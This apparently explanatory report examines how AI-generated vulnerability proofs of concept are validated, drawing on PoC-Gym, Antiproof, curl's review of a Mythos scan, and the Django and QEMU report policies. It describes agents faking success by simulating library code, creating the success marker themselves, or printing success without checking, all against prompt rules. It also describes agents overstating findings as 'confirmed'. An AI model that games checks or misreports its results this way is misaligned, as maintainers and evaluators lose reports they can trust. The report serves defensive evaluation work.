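| Model | Reported success, no path | Reached the flaw, no path | Reported success, with path | Reached the flaw, with path |
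|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Total (of 60) | 52 | 22 | 31 | 21 |

With the paths, false successes fell from 30 to 10. The number of programs that reached the flaw hardly changed, even though the models had up to five tries instead of one. The paths and the sink condition seem to have filtered out bad attacks without helping the models write better ones. The two settings differ in both the prompt and the success check, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

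The filter changed Claude Sonnet 4's results on plexus-archiver, a library for unpacking archives. Without a path, the model reported success after three attempts, costing $0.86, but its program never reached the flaw. With a path, every run used all ten attempts and failed. These failures look worse in the table of reported successes, but they are more accurate than the false success.

Across all 338 runs, 116 programs met the success conditions. *POC-GYM*, a revised paper presented at a workshop in June 2026, reports that 65 of these reached the vulnerable location, covering 12 of the 20 flaws.

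The February version also reported a manual review that judged 71.5% of the successes invalid, which would be about 83 of the 116, leaving 33. This figure is less certain than the trace result, because the revised version describes a narrower review in which the researchers read only the programs that had failed the trace comparison, to find out why. Such a review couldn't have found further failures. If the February review did cover all 116, about half of the programs that reached the flaw still didn't exploit it.

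Gezgin and colleagues also compared PoC-Gym with an earlier system, FaultLine, on 14 shared flaws. With Claude Sonnet 4, PoC-Gym reached 8 and FaultLine succeeded on 5. But four of FaultLine's failures happened because the projects wouldn't build, which has little to do with the quality of its attacks.

### Producing the effect without the attack

The flaw in plexus-archiver, CVE-2018-1002200, is a Zip Slip vulnerability. An archive stores a name for each file inside it, and a name can include "../", which refers to the parent folder. If the library doesn't check for this, unpacking a malicious archive writes a file outside the intended folder.

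One generated program for this flaw contained its own unpacking function, labeled in a comment as a simulation of the library's vulnerable logic. The function didn't check the names, so it had the flaw, but the library's unpacking code never ran. Another program unpacked the archive with Java's standard classes. It then created a marker file itself, checked that the marker existed and reported success. Neither program's result would change with the repaired version of plexus-archiver.

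A generated program for plexus-utils, a library that other Java programs use to run system commands, did call the real library. The library mishandled quotation marks, so text that should have been a harmless argument could run as a command (CVE-2017-1000487). The sign of success was a file that an injected command would create. The generated program created this file by asking the library to run the ordinary file-creation command with that file name. This required no injection, because the program chose the command itself. In a real attack, the application would choose the command and the attacker would control only part of its input.

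Gezgin and colleagues describe three further patterns:

- **Hardcoded result:** a program for the Apache Dubbo framework brought its own script engine, so the "attack" ran in a component that Dubbo doesn't contain.
- **Bad validation:** another program for Dubbo looked for a file that the attack should have created, but could print the success marker even if the file was missing. A comment argued that reaching the relevant code was enough.
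- **Forced attempts:** a program for Apache UIMA listed a class's methods, picked those with names such as "unpack" or "extract", and called them with various arguments in the hope that one would work.

A check on the final effect can't catch a simulation or the direct call in plexus-utils, because both produce the same result as a real attack. The generated program runs on the same machine as the library and has permission to create the file itself.

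The prompt had forbidden most of this. It told the agent to start from a realistic public entry point, avoid calling deep helper functions directly or reimplementing complex library classes, and print the marker only after checking the effect. PoC-Gym didn't enforce these rules, so a program that broke them could still pass.

A simple control would be to also run each program on the repaired version of the project. Each PoC-Gym task includes that version, but the success check uses only the vulnerable one. A program that only simulates the attack or uses the library normally would still produce the effect after the repair, which would expose it. This control works only for known flaws, because a newly reported flaw has no repaired version to test.

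### What the sink condition misses

The sink condition catches a simulation, in which the library's code never runs, but it doesn't show that an attacker's data reached that code. Gezgin and colleagues reproduce the log of a run on JeecgBoot, a platform for building business applications. The program executed the sink but not the source, and covered only four of the path's eight steps. In the earlier buffer example, a harness that calls the copying function directly with n = 64 would also satisfy a sink condition, even if every real caller rejects that value.

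The path ends in JeecgBoot's own SQL injection filter, at the line that logs a warning about a suspicious value. A program that reaches this line may have shown only that the filter detected the attack.

Language models had chosen the paths and written the goals, and some of these were wrong. A quarter of the goal descriptions were unrelated to the actual flaw. For the Java library hutool, one selected path led through code that opens Java archive (JAR) files, while the flaw was in the code that unpacks zip archives. The sink condition made this error worse by requiring the agent to reach the wrong code.

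All three models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably reach more of the flaws. But a program that prints its own success marker is weak evidence, no matter which model writes it.

### Antiproof: starting from the attacker's position

*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for new vulnerabilities and tests them against running software. Its attacker is an outsider who controls only what a realistic installation receives across a trust boundary, such as network requests. A flaw is exploitable only if it gives this attacker a new ability. The plexus-utils program would fail under this definition because it started with the ability it was supposed to gain.

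Shakevsky and colleagues say the systems they tested don't define their threat models precisely, so language models infer the usual installation and its trust boundaries from the official documentation. This shortcut is questionable for targets such as the Linux kernel and QEMU, which publish their own rules about which attackers count.

Antiproof works in three stages. In the synthesis stage, language models study known vulnerabilities and write detectors, programs that search code for particular patterns. The models refine each detector until it finds every known example with few false alarms. In the detection stage, one detector divides the project into parts, another lists the entry points that outsiders can reach, and others look for dangerous operations connected to those entry points. In the validation stage, Antiproof tries to prove that each candidate vulnerability is real.

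The detection stage asks only whether a chain of calls connects an entry point to the dangerous operation. It ignores the values passed along the way, so the 32-byte buffer would pass even if its caller rejects everything above 31. The looseness is deliberate. When the researchers required the data itself to flow from one end to the other, the number of candidates in their benchmark projects fell from 32,705 to 2,028, but Antiproof found only 46 of the 66 known vulnerabilities instead of 64. (The stricter analysis was also much slower, and a 20-minute limit per project may explain some of the loss.)

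Restricting the search to the attack surface was a safer filter. It removed 31% of the 47,280 candidates and lost none of the known vulnerabilities that Antiproof had found without it.

### What counts as proof

Antiproof requires two kinds of proof. A proof of vulnerability shows the fault in isolation, in a copy of the software where a sanitizer or an added check crashes the program when the fault is triggered. This evidence is much the same as a crash in a harness. A proof of exploitability must give the attacker a new ability in a complete installation without the sanitizer or added checks.

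For the second kind, Antiproof runs the software in a container or virtual machine with an oracle, a small trusted program that sets a challenge and checks the result. The agent writing the attack works from a separate container and can reach the software only over the network. Most challenges use a secret that the oracle generates at random:

| Attacker ability | What the oracle accepts as proof |
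|---|---|
| Run code | The target runs a prepared script, which writes the secret to a file |
| Read files | The attack returns the secret from a file on the target |
| Write files | The secret appears in a file that didn't exist before |
| Make the server send requests | A listener receives the secret from the target, not directly from the attacker |
| Bypass authentication | The attack returns a secret that is available only when an unauthenticated request reaches a protected page |
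| Deny service | The target crashes, fails its health check or never finishes |

PoC-Gym also used new files as signs of success, but its generated program could create the file itself. Antiproof's agent can change the target's files only through the target, so a simulated unpacking function would create the file in the agent's own container, and the oracle would ignore it.

For the same reason, Antiproof doesn't cover cross-site scripting, in which the attack runs in a victim's browser. The browser is on the client side, where an attacker may control the code, so the agent might fake the evidence.

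The test for denial of service is weaker because it involves no secret. An agent could perhaps make a small test server fail its health check just by overloading it with requests, which would show little about the software. The researchers don't report how many accepted proofs were of this kind.

Before any attack, another agent checks that the environment contains the right version and configuration, that it starts and shuts down properly, and that an attacker with the stated privileges can reach the component. It also checks that the evidence will come from the target or its operating system, so that the attack program can't produce it alone. People also review the oracles and environments. Antiproof reuses each environment for many findings, so reviewing them takes much less work than reviewing every report.

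### How well Antiproof performed

The benchmark combined 46 vulnerabilities from bug-bounty programmes with 20 that a US government catalogue lists as exploited in real attacks. Antiproof found 64 of the 66 with GPT-5.5, and 59 to 62 with four other models. The static-analysis tool Semgrep found 17. Language-model agents working without Antiproof for 30 minutes per project found 37 to 39 on average.

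The 97% detection rate may be too high. Shakevsky and colleagues collected more than 400 vulnerability reports from the projects they evaluated, and they don't say that they kept the benchmark's vulnerabilities out of the data used to refine the detectors. The benchmark also contains only real vulnerabilities, so it can't be used to measure how often Antiproof confirms a false one.

Antiproof's scan of 50 widely used projects comes closer to answering that question. It found 17,574 candidates and produced 1,212 proofs of vulnerability and 510 proofs of exploitability, for $2,828 in total. So it did not demonstrate an attack for more than half of the faults it could demonstrate in isolation.

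The results differed sharply by programming language. In the 12 projects written mainly in C, the number of accepted proofs fell from 605 in isolation to 98 (16%) against the running software. In the other 38 projects, it fell from 607 to 412 (68%). FreeBSD had the largest drop, from 180 to 3. The low share for C fits the pattern in harness-generated crashes.

A maintainer who discarded all 702 unproved faults would probably miss some real vulnerabilities. A rejection shows only that one attack failed. The agent may have lacked the skill, or needed a second vulnerability for the attack to work. Models also sometimes refuse to write attacks.

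The 510 accepted proofs are also not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. The researchers selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVE entries by publication. They don't report how many of the 100 the review confirmed, so the rate of false confirmations is unknown.

### When the starting position is wrong

Antiproof's oracle can confirm that an attack worked from a given position, but not that a real attacker could be there. If the environment exposes an administration service that operators normally keep private, an attack on it may pass every check and still be a false confirmation. The table compares how each kind of check would treat four faulty proofs:

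| Faulty proof | Check on the effect | Check that the sink ran | Antiproof's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the expected file itself | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Runs its own copy of the vulnerable code | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Calls an internal function with values that no caller passes | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Uses an interface that attackers can't reach | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts if the environment wrongly exposes the interface |

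Shakevsky and colleagues acknowledge that Antiproof may report attacks outside a project's threat model. They also warn of the opposite mistake, in which maintainers dismiss a flaw as out of scope while attackers are already exploiting it. They do not say how many of their own disclosures led to such disputes. Both sides can be right about the facts, as when a maintainer has told operators never to connect a service to the internet and attackers break into the installations of those who did.

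The choice of environment matters even more for a library. A library usually has no network interface of its own, so someone has to choose a program that uses it, and that choice can decide the verdict. For example, the one-byte FlexBuffers message would fail against FlatBuffers' own command-line tool but cause the illegal read in a server that skips verification.

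## curl: reported flaws that the API documentation already rules out

Antiproof's language models had to infer how people normally use a piece of software, but curl's developers have documented much of this. curl is a command-line tool for transferring files, and its library, libcurl, lets other programs transfer them too. The manual describes which uses libcurl supports, and a separate policy lists bugs that the project doesn't treat as vulnerabilities. In May 2026, the manual ruled out most of the vulnerabilities claimed in a report produced with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

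### The Mythos report

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of 178,000 lines of curl code with Anthropic's Mythos. Someone else ran the scan and sent the report to Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", which the AI had confirmed itself. curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them and rejected three as false positives because the API documentation already described the shortcomings. The team classed another as an ordinary bug and accepted the remaining one as a low-severity vulnerability.

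The agent had worked to a strict standard. The full report, published as *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06* (bagder, 2026) under Stenberg's GitHub username, sets five conditions for a finding:

- the dangerous value comes from the network, a file or the user;
- no earlier check in the call chain stops it;
- the types of the variables don't rule it out;
- a normal build includes the code and can reach it;
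- the report states the consequence concretely.

These conditions would have caught the harness that passed random bytes to LibRaw and the 32-byte buffer whose caller rejects long input. But none of them requires checking whether the manual allows a program to use libcurl in the way that exposes the flaw.

Three of the five findings concern connection reuse. Setting up an encrypted connection takes time, so libcurl keeps connections open after a transfer finishes and reuses them for later transfers if the settings match. A flaw arises when the comparison leaves out a setting that matters.

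| Finding | Severity in the report | How the agent tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Some builds accept certificate settings for a proxy but ignore them | Low | Ran a test program |
| Connection reuse ignores the settings that verify an SSH server's identity | Not rated separately | Read the code |
| Connection reuse ignores encryption settings after STARTTLS | Low to medium | Read the code |
| Connection reuse ignores which SSH key the user chose | Medium | Ran a test against a real SSH server |
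| Threads can corrupt a shared list of encrypted-only sites | Medium | Read the code |

The team accepted the STARTTLS finding. STARTTLS is a command that switches a plain-text connection, for example to a mail server, to encryption. Suppose a program turns certificate checks off for its first transfer, and an attacker on the network intercepts the connection. The program turns the checks on for a second transfer to the same server, but libcurl reuses the intercepted connection, so the check never runs. The fault is libcurl's, because the program used a documented setting correctly and didn't get the protection it should provide. curl's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026), the advisory for the flaw, credits it to "Andrew Nesbitt (powered by Mythos)". Version 8.21.0 fixed it in June.

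The team accepted one vulnerability, which had no proof of concept, and rejected four others, two of which had working demonstrations. The more dramatic demonstration used a test server that trusted Alice's key but not Bob's. A transfer with Alice's key logged in, and a second transfer in the same program, with Bob's key, then succeeded over Alice's connection.

The agent traced this mix-up to a comparison that was supposed to prevent it but always succeeds, because the new transfer hasn't loaded its key yet, the old connection has already erased its own, and libcurl treats two empty values as equal. curl had treated the missing check as a vulnerability three years earlier, in *CVE-2023-27538*, and the agent concluded that the fix had no effect in the current code. Stenberg doesn't say whether the mix-up was the ordinary bug or one of the three documented shortcomings.

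The finding about SSH servers wasn't new to the project either. In April, curl had marked a report of the same behaviour "not applicable" and closed it. The proof of concept in that report, intrax71's *Missing server identity policy enforcement in SSH connection reuse* (2026), made one transfer without checking the server's identity and a second with a setting that should have made the check fail. When the second transfer reused the first connection, the program printed "VULNERABLE". The reuse was real, but the program itself had opened the first connection without the check and shared it. The argument continued after the Mythos scan, when byteray_ltd complained in a June report, *SSH/SFTP connection reuse can bypass SSH key identity after ssh_config_matches removal* (2026), that curl had removed the comparison function altogether.

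The documentation that rules out the two remaining findings is easy to identify. The Mythos report itself notes that the manual limits the proxy settings to builds with the OpenSSL or GnuTLS encryption libraries. curl's manual also states that programs can't share the list of encrypted-only sites, called HSTS, between threads that run at the same time.

### The rule on API misuse

curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the general rule. If a problem occurs only when an application uses the API in an undocumented way, or in a way the documentation rules out, the team will probably not consider it a security problem. The word "probably" matters, because the policy also accepts that people may disagree about what the documentation means, and that the team may be persuaded.

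An API contract divides the work between the library and the caller. For example, curl's security guide for application developers warns that libcurl sends HTTP headers exactly as it receives them. If a web service copies a visitor's text into a header, it has to remove line breaks first, or the visitor can end that header early and add another.

An agent could easily write a program that passes libcurl a header containing a line break, and the request would include an extra header every time. That wouldn't show a fault in libcurl, because a developer may want to send unusual bytes, and libcurl has no way to distinguish the developer's text from a stranger's. Only the application's developers know where the text comes from, so only they can decide what to remove. If a real web service passes on a stranger's text without removing line breaks, the service has a vulnerability that its developers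 have to fix.

By the same rule, a program that follows the manual and is still harmed would be good evidence against a library. The STARTTLS finding describes such a program. FuzzingBrain's audit applied much the same standard to harnesses, which also call the library.

Mythos isn't the only source of such reports. Some contracts are also harder to follow than the one on headers. According to the security guide, an address for SCP, a protocol for copying files over SSH, can contain commands that the remote machine will run. An application must therefore check any SCP address that a stranger supplied before downloading from it. A developer who thinks of an address as harmless data could easily miss this.

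### Attackers and crashes that don't count

Other exclusions concern who the attacker is. The best known covers crashes caused by crafted command lines. Someone who can trick a user into running a particular curl command could just as well trick them into running one that deletes all their files, so the crash gives the attacker no new power. The policy also excludes flaws in test code, debug builds, and experimental features that are off by default. It applies a stricter standard to attacks that require existing access to the victim's machine or local network.

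The exclusion for crashes is instead based on how little harm they do. If a malicious server can make curl crash but do nothing worse, the team usually doesn't treat this as a vulnerability, even though the attacker controls the input and the crash would pass every test of reachability in this field. The team argues that a malicious server can already stall a transfer or send endless data, and that applications should be able to cope with an ordinary crash.

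That argument is convincing for a command-line tool, which the user can run again. It is weaker for a server with libcurl built in, because a crash also ends whatever the process was doing for other people. The policy allows exceptions in special circumstances, which leaves room for such cases. It also excludes small memory leaks for a similar reason, since long-running programs need to handle growing memory use anyway.

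### An agent that applied the policy to its own findings

Nesbitt's work with Mythos was also an informal test of whether an agent can use such a list. The policy is a file in curl's source code, so an agent exploring the project can read it. The Mythos report cites this file and lists four bugs as real but outside curl's threat model.

The most striking report described a stack overflow. curl's -F option adds a part to a web form, and curl links each part to the one before it. Two functions process the parts by calling themselves once per part. Each call uses some of the stack, a limited area of memory, and nothing limits the number of parts. The agent wrote a configuration file of about 150,000 lines, each adding one part, and ran curl with it. ASan reported a stack overflow at the line of code the agent had predicted.

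This is much better evidence than a typical harness crash. The agent ran the complete program, gave it an ordinary file through its normal interface, and got a sanitizer report. It still didn't call the bug a vulnerability, because an attacker would have to persuade somebody to run curl with the attacker's file. The policy's paragraph on this mentions only command lines, but the agent reasonably extended it to configuration files, which contain the same options.

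The agent treated a second crash the same way. curl can expand a range of numbers in a web address into a series of downloads, and when a range ended at the largest 64-bit number, curl added one to it. The other two demoted bugs were small memory leaks. If the agent had reported all four as vulnerabilities, the team would have received nine claims instead of five, only one of which it accepted. Stenberg writes that the team was investigating every bug in the report and fixing those it agreed with. He counted about twenty, with hardly any false positives.

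One trial shows that an agent can do this, but not how much the policy helped. Measuring the policy's effect would require running the same scan with and without the file, preferably on several projects. Mythos may also have known curl's rules from its training data, and a less capable model might ignore them or apply them too broadly.

The same trial also shows where a written policy may fall short. The file contains the rule on API misuse, yet three of the five "confirmed" findings described documented shortcomings. The agent had compared the proxy settings with their manual pages, noticed the restriction and kept the finding. The misuse rule is probably harder to apply because the agent must find the relevant sentence in the manual and accept that it settles the matter, whereas it can check for a "small memory leak" or "crafted command line" by looking at the bug itself. libcurl has more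 than 300 options for a single transfer, so the agent has a lot to search. Lyu and colleagues' FuzzAgent had the same difficulty.

An agent held to a strict standard for findings can still miss vulnerabilities. Version 8.21.0 of curl fixed 18, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that one had been in the code since 2001. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) cites a count by the security company AISLE, which credited itself with six of the 18 and researchers using Anthropic's models with one.

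### When the manual changes and the code doesn't

The strongest objection to curl's rule is that a project could use documentation to excuse bad design. It could respond to a flaw by documenting the dangerous use as unsupported, and every later report of that flaw would then count as a report of misuse. The finding about threads is close to an example of this.

libcurl removes a site from the HSTS list when it looks the site up and finds that the entry has expired. If two threads look up the same expired entry at once, both may free the same memory. In March 2023 curl's *CVE-2023-27537* (2023) acknowledged this problem as a low-severity vulnerability. The project had added the sharing feature without considering threads, and nothing in the documentation warned developers about it.

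The patch, *CURLSHOPT_SHARE.3* (Stenberg, 2023), fixed the flaw by changing only the manual. It added that sharing the HSTS list between threads isn't supported. It also reworded an older warning about sharing connections between threads, replacing a reference to "a known bug" with a statement that this isn't supported either. A program that shared the list between threads therefore went from being exposed to a libcurl vulnerability to misusing libcurl, with no change to any code.

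The agent's report wrongly describes the 2023 fix as a lock (a mechanism that makes threads take turns) that curl had added in one place and forgotten in four others. If the agent had relied on the advisory, it would have known that curl had deliberately left the problem to callers.

That doesn't answer the objection, because attackers don't care who is to blame. Stenberg puts the number of curl installations at over twenty billion, so even a rare mistake by application developers could affect many people. Developers who started sharing the HSTS list before the manual changed have little reason to read it again, although there were probably few of them because the feature was only weeks old. According to the Mythos report, libcurl locks the shared cookie list 18 lines before it updates the HSTS list without a lock. A developer who has safely shared cookies between threads could easily assume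 that HSTS works the same way. The agent proposed adding locks in four places, which would protect every program that shares the HSTS list between threads.

In curl's defence, the project disclosed the change in an advisory, which left support for threads as a future improvement. Maintainers also have to be able to say what their library doesn't support. Otherwise they would be responsible for every program that somebody could write with it.

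A library also can't prevent some kinds of misuse. On Windows, opening certain file paths makes the operating system contact another computer, so a `file://` URL from a stranger can cause an unwanted connection. curl treated this as a vulnerability in 2019 and tried to filter out the dangerous paths, but the team then learned of several other ways to trigger the connection. In its security guide, the curl project now describes this as a weakness or feature of Windows that curl can't protect against, and tells developers to disable `file://` URLs or accept the risk. Relying mainly on an incomplete filter would have given developers false confidence.

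Redirects are a case where the library could take over the caller's duty. A web server can answer a request by sending the client to another address, and a malicious server might choose a private file on the client's own machine. libcurl can distinguish an address chosen by the server from one chosen by the application, so by default it refuses redirects to files and follows only those to HTTP, HTTPS, FTP and FTPS addresses. This default protects even developers who have never read about the danger, and an application that needs something else can change the setting.

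The 2011 C standard went further and removed gets, a function that reads a line of text into a buffer without being given the buffer's size. Documenting the danger wasn't enough, because a caller can't use gets safely on outside data, however carefully they read the manual.

These examples suggest asking whether a careful caller can follow the documented rules, and whether the library has the information to enforce them. Callers are responsible for headers because they can follow the rules and libcurl lacks the information to enforce them. Responsibility for the HSTS list is less clear, since a program can avoid sharing the list but libcurl could also lock it.

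curl's position is weakest on the proxy settings. An application can ask libcurl to reject proxy certificates that their issuer has revoked. In a build that doesn't support this, libcurl ignores the request but returns the code for success. For the equivalent setting on an ordinary connection, it returns an error. The manual does state the restriction, and the main certificate checks still run, so the team had grounds to reject the finding as a vulnerability. But a developer who checks every return code would reasonably believe that the protection was active. Returning the same error in both cases would tell them otherwise, although some existing programs would stop working until their developers noticed.

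### Reporting after the bounty

curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026, after a stream of poor AI-written reports. The bounty had rewarded the kind of finding discussed here. According to intrax71, two earlier connection-reuse flaws earned their finders $2,400 and $480. Ending it removed the financial reason to send in a doubtful claim, but intrax71's own report arrived after the payments had stopped.

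Researchers can still report vulnerabilities privately through the HackerOne platform. Under its current policy, the curl team now asks them to report anything below high severity in the project's public issue tracker on GitHub, or preferably to propose a fix there. The team also asks them to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated text. It publishes private reports after handling them, whether or not they were valid.

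Public handling suits disputes about API misuse because anyone who knows the library can point to the relevant page of the manual, so the small security team doesn't have to answer every claim alone. But a real flaw may also become public before a fixed version is available, which makes the severity rating more important. Outside organisations don't always agree with curl's ratings. curl rated the STARTTLS flaw low, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8286* rates it important and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 8.1 out of 10. Under the current policy, curl would ask the finder of such a flaw to report it in public.

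The maintainers also took all of July 2026 off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg says they felt relief almost immediately, because reports had been taking time they wanted to spend on new features and gaps in the documentation. After they reopened, some of the reports they received were serious. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that the team had moved the October release earlier because one report described only the third high-severity flaw in curl since 2021.

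## Django and QEMU: rejecting reports that assume the wrong attacker

Like curl, Django and QEMU publish rules about which reports count as vulnerabilities. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and the attacker is normally a visitor to such a site. QEMU runs virtual machines (simulated computers), and the attacker is normally someone who controls the software inside one. In both projects, a proof of concept can work exactly as its author describes and still assume capabilities that no attacker has.

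### Django's rule on user input

Django's security policy makes website developers responsible for sanitising user input, which means checking or cleaning whatever a visitor sends before using it. A report is invalid if the flaw appears only because the example code skips this step. The policy gives two examples, both of them views (functions that answer a web request):

- One view takes an email address from the request and passes it straight to send_mail, Django's function for sending email. The corrected version puts the address through a Django form first, and sends the message only if the form accepts it.
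- The other view passes the visitor's text to extra(), which adds raw SQL, the language of database queries, to a query. This lets the visitor change what the query does.

Both examples run, and a visitor could attack a website that contained either. But the vulnerability would be in the application, as it is when an application passes unchecked headers to libcurl. Django can't block dangerous SQL in extra(), because the method's purpose is to give developers full control over the query.

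Language models make this kind of report easier to produce. In *Emphasise user responsibility within "Reporting security issues" to detail invalid reports*, Boyce proposed writing the rule down and mentioned a reporter who considered a report valid because "even ChatGPT" had generated the insecure code. An agent can write a faulty website, attack it, and report the result as a flaw in Django. The policy now excludes exploits in AI-generated code that ignores security best practices.

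Some of Django's other rules are numerical limits on what an attacker can send. A proof of concept can't rely on request headers or web addresses over 8 KB, because the servers that normally stand in front of Django reject them. The body of a request can't exceed 2.5 MB, Django's default limit, and the input to the template language, which builds web pages, can't exceed 100 KB. An agent can check these limits before it reports a vulnerability. Another rule, that the code must plausibly exist in a production website, takes more judgement to apply. It excludes unsafe direct calls to Django's private functions.

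People who use AI tools must name them, explain what they used them for, and verify that the problem is real. The team closes reports that look like unverified AI output without replying, and may ban people who keep sending them. These rules were in place by July 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted them. The policy also instructs AI tools to point out anything in the report that might break the rules, and to end the report with the meaning of life, according to those who inspired the name "Python", and their stance on P = NP, a famous problem in computer science. If a report ends this way, presumably a model wrote it after reading the policy, and the person who sent it didn't read it first.

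### The prepared reply on slugify and normalize_username

Django's *Security Team* page contains prepared replies to common reports. One covers the helper functions slugify and normalize_username. slugify turns a title such as "My First Post" into "my-first-post" for use in a web address, and normalize_username converts variants of the same character, such as full-width and ordinary letters, to one standard form. The reply rejects the report under the sanitising rule because the reported behaviour depends on passing "unbounded, unvalidated user input" to functions that aren't meant for raw input.

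The reply doesn't name the behaviour, but it is probably slow text conversion. Tariq (2025), in *NFKC normalization DoS vulnerability in Django 4.2 LTS*, lists both functions among those that use a Unicode conversion called NFKC, which is slow on Windows for long strings. According to this public ticket, an input of more than 10,000 characters could occupy a server for seconds or minutes. (In slugify, the conversion happens only if the developer allows Unicode characters in the result.)

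A reporter can demonstrate the slowness with a few lines of Python that time a call to normalize_username with a huge string. Like a direct call to an internal C function, this doesn't show that an attacker can supply those arguments. Tariq's ticket lists three affected views, including the login page, but doesn't trace a request from any of them to either function.

Django has accepted the same slowness as a vulnerability when a request reached it through a documented form field that the developer had used as intended. In 2023, Django fixed CVE-2023-46695 in UsernameField, which converted whatever a visitor submitted, even if it was far too long to be a valid username. The fix skips the conversion for values over the field's maximum length, because the form will reject them anyway. In March 2026, Django (2026) announced a similar fix for CVE-2026-25673 in URLField, which called a standard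 Python function that performs the same slow conversion on Windows.

A valid report about normalize_username would need the same kind of evidence. The reporter would build a minimal Django project from documented components, such as a sign-up page, and send it one request of less than 2.5 MB. The project would have to pass the long username to the function without relying on unsafe code written by the reporter, and the delay would have to occur on supported versions of Django and Python. Since the 2023 fix, UsernameField no longer provides an obvious route to the function for long usernames, so the reporter would need to find another.

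A valid report is even harder to write for slugify. If the reporter's own view calls slugify on an unchecked title, the report breaks the sanitising rule. If the view first limits the title to 200 characters, slugify has little text to process. A valid report would need to show a documented part of Django that calls slugify on a visitor's text before anything checks the length.

The reply is less convincing about what developers should expect. The purpose of slugify is to process titles, and on many websites visitors write the titles, so a developer could reasonably assume that the function can handle a long one. Tariq proposed cutting the text to 200 characters inside slugify, which would protect such developers even if Django never called the problem a vulnerability.

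Other replies ask for better evidence or provide some. For reports about special characters in column aliases, the team wants an exploit that changes the query and runs successfully, and a database crash isn't enough. The reply about very long passwords includes a short test program in which Django took an average of 281 milliseconds to process a password of about 2.5 MB, the largest that fits in a request. A reporter who disagrees can run the program and dispute the number, whereas the slugify reply offers only a rule to argue about.

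### When Django accepts unsanitised input

The sanitising rule has exceptions. In early 2026, Django described six vulnerabilities it had just fixed. One of them, CVE-2026-1207, required a developer to pass unsanitised input to a rarely used feature for geographic databases. The team accepted it as a vulnerability because the input was a parameter, a value that Django is supposed to keep separate from the surrounding SQL. Developers rely on that separation, so Django was at fault for failing to maintain it.

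Two more of the six concerned column names that users choose. The team gives a plausible example of a website that lets visitors name part of a database query, careless as that may seem. Its users build their own reports and label the totals. The label then works much like a parameter, and the developer would want some protection.

So the team has to ask both whether the example code sanitised its input and whether a careful developer would have expected to do so. Almost every recent report is a variation on an earlier vulnerability, and each decision becomes a precedent for the next variation. The team has considered placing more responsibility on developers and confirming fewer vulnerabilities, but worries about "underreacting". One developer has proposed redesigning the code that handles column names, which might end a series of these disputes.

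### QEMU's security boundary

The guest is the software inside a virtual machine, and the host is the physical computer that runs it. QEMU's *Security* promises to protect the host and other guests from a malicious guest when QEMU runs with hardware virtualisation. In this mode, the guest's code runs directly on the processor, with support from a system such as Linux's KVM. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines this way, so a customer may be an attacker. The promise covers only certain simulated machines, such as the PC model q35.

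QEMU can also imitate a different processor in software, using its Tiny Code Generator (TCG). Much of this code is old, and its developers didn't write it to withstand attack. The project therefore doesn't treat bugs that arise under TCG as security bugs, and tells users not to rely on TCG to contain a hostile guest. An agent that tests QEMU without hardware virtualisation is using TCG, perhaps without noticing. If it finds a crash in a simulated network card, it should repeat the test with KVM on a supported machine before calling the crash a vulnerability.

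Some crashes don't count as security bugs even with KVM. If a guest's administrator makes QEMU abort (stop itself deliberately after reaching a condition that should be impossible), only that guest goes down, and the administrator could have shut it down anyway. If an ordinary user of the guest can trigger the abort, the bug may count, because it lets that user take the guest down for everyone else using it.

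The QEMU project had applied such rules for years before Berrangé began writing them down in July 2026, in *[PATCH] docs*. The maintainers didn't fully agree on them. One rule says that a guest's ability to make QEMU use enormous amounts of memory is usually not a security flaw, partly because Linux will normally stop the process responsible. Michael Tsirkin replied that the memory use was a bug to fix, and that on his own computer Linux seemed to stop Firefox instead about half the time.

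### The 4,000-word migration report

Live migration moves a running virtual machine to another host. QEMU on the source host sends the guest's memory and device state as a stream of bytes, and QEMU on the destination rebuilds the machine from them. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, QEMU developer Bennée (2026) describes a report of nearly 4,000 words about this process. The report came with a purpose-built harness that altered the stream until the receiving QEMU aborted. Bennée found the text persuasive but couldn't tell whether the problem was critical, and expected that a migration expert would have to decide.

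The harness proves that a corrupt stream can stop the receiver. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on who could corrupt the stream:

| Possible attacker | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|
| Software inside the guest | Device settings that the source copies into the stream |
| Somebody on the network between the hosts | Every byte, if the connection is unprotected |
| Somebody who can edit a saved copy of the machine | Every byte of the file |
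| Somebody who has taken over QEMU on the source host | Every byte |

In July 2026, Rosas (2026) added a rule on migration streams to QEMU's documentation, in *[PATCH v2] docs*. The rule assumes that the operator protects the stream, for example by isolating the network or encrypting the connection, so altering the stream isn't a valid attack. An abort at the destination isn't a security issue either, because the original virtual machine is still running on the source host. In the discussion of Berrangé's patch, Rosas said an earlier draft was meant to consider only data that a genuine source produces.

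In the terms used for the 32-byte buffer, this rule changes R, the set of calls an attacker can produce. R includes every value the format allows if an attacker can write any bytes into the stream, but if the attacker controls only the guest, it includes only the values a genuine source would send on the guest's behalf. The harness in Bennée's example tests the larger set.

In another public report, *virtio-serial migration state can abort destination QEMU*, Qian (2026) took a legitimate migration stream and changed the number of entries in a list to 1,025, one more than the receiver's array can hold. QEMU detected that the number was too large and aborted. A source whose own array has the same limit shouldn't send 1,025, so the crash probably requires somebody to edit the stream. Under the July rule, neither the editing nor the abort would count.

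### Why the rule doesn't remove the need for an expert

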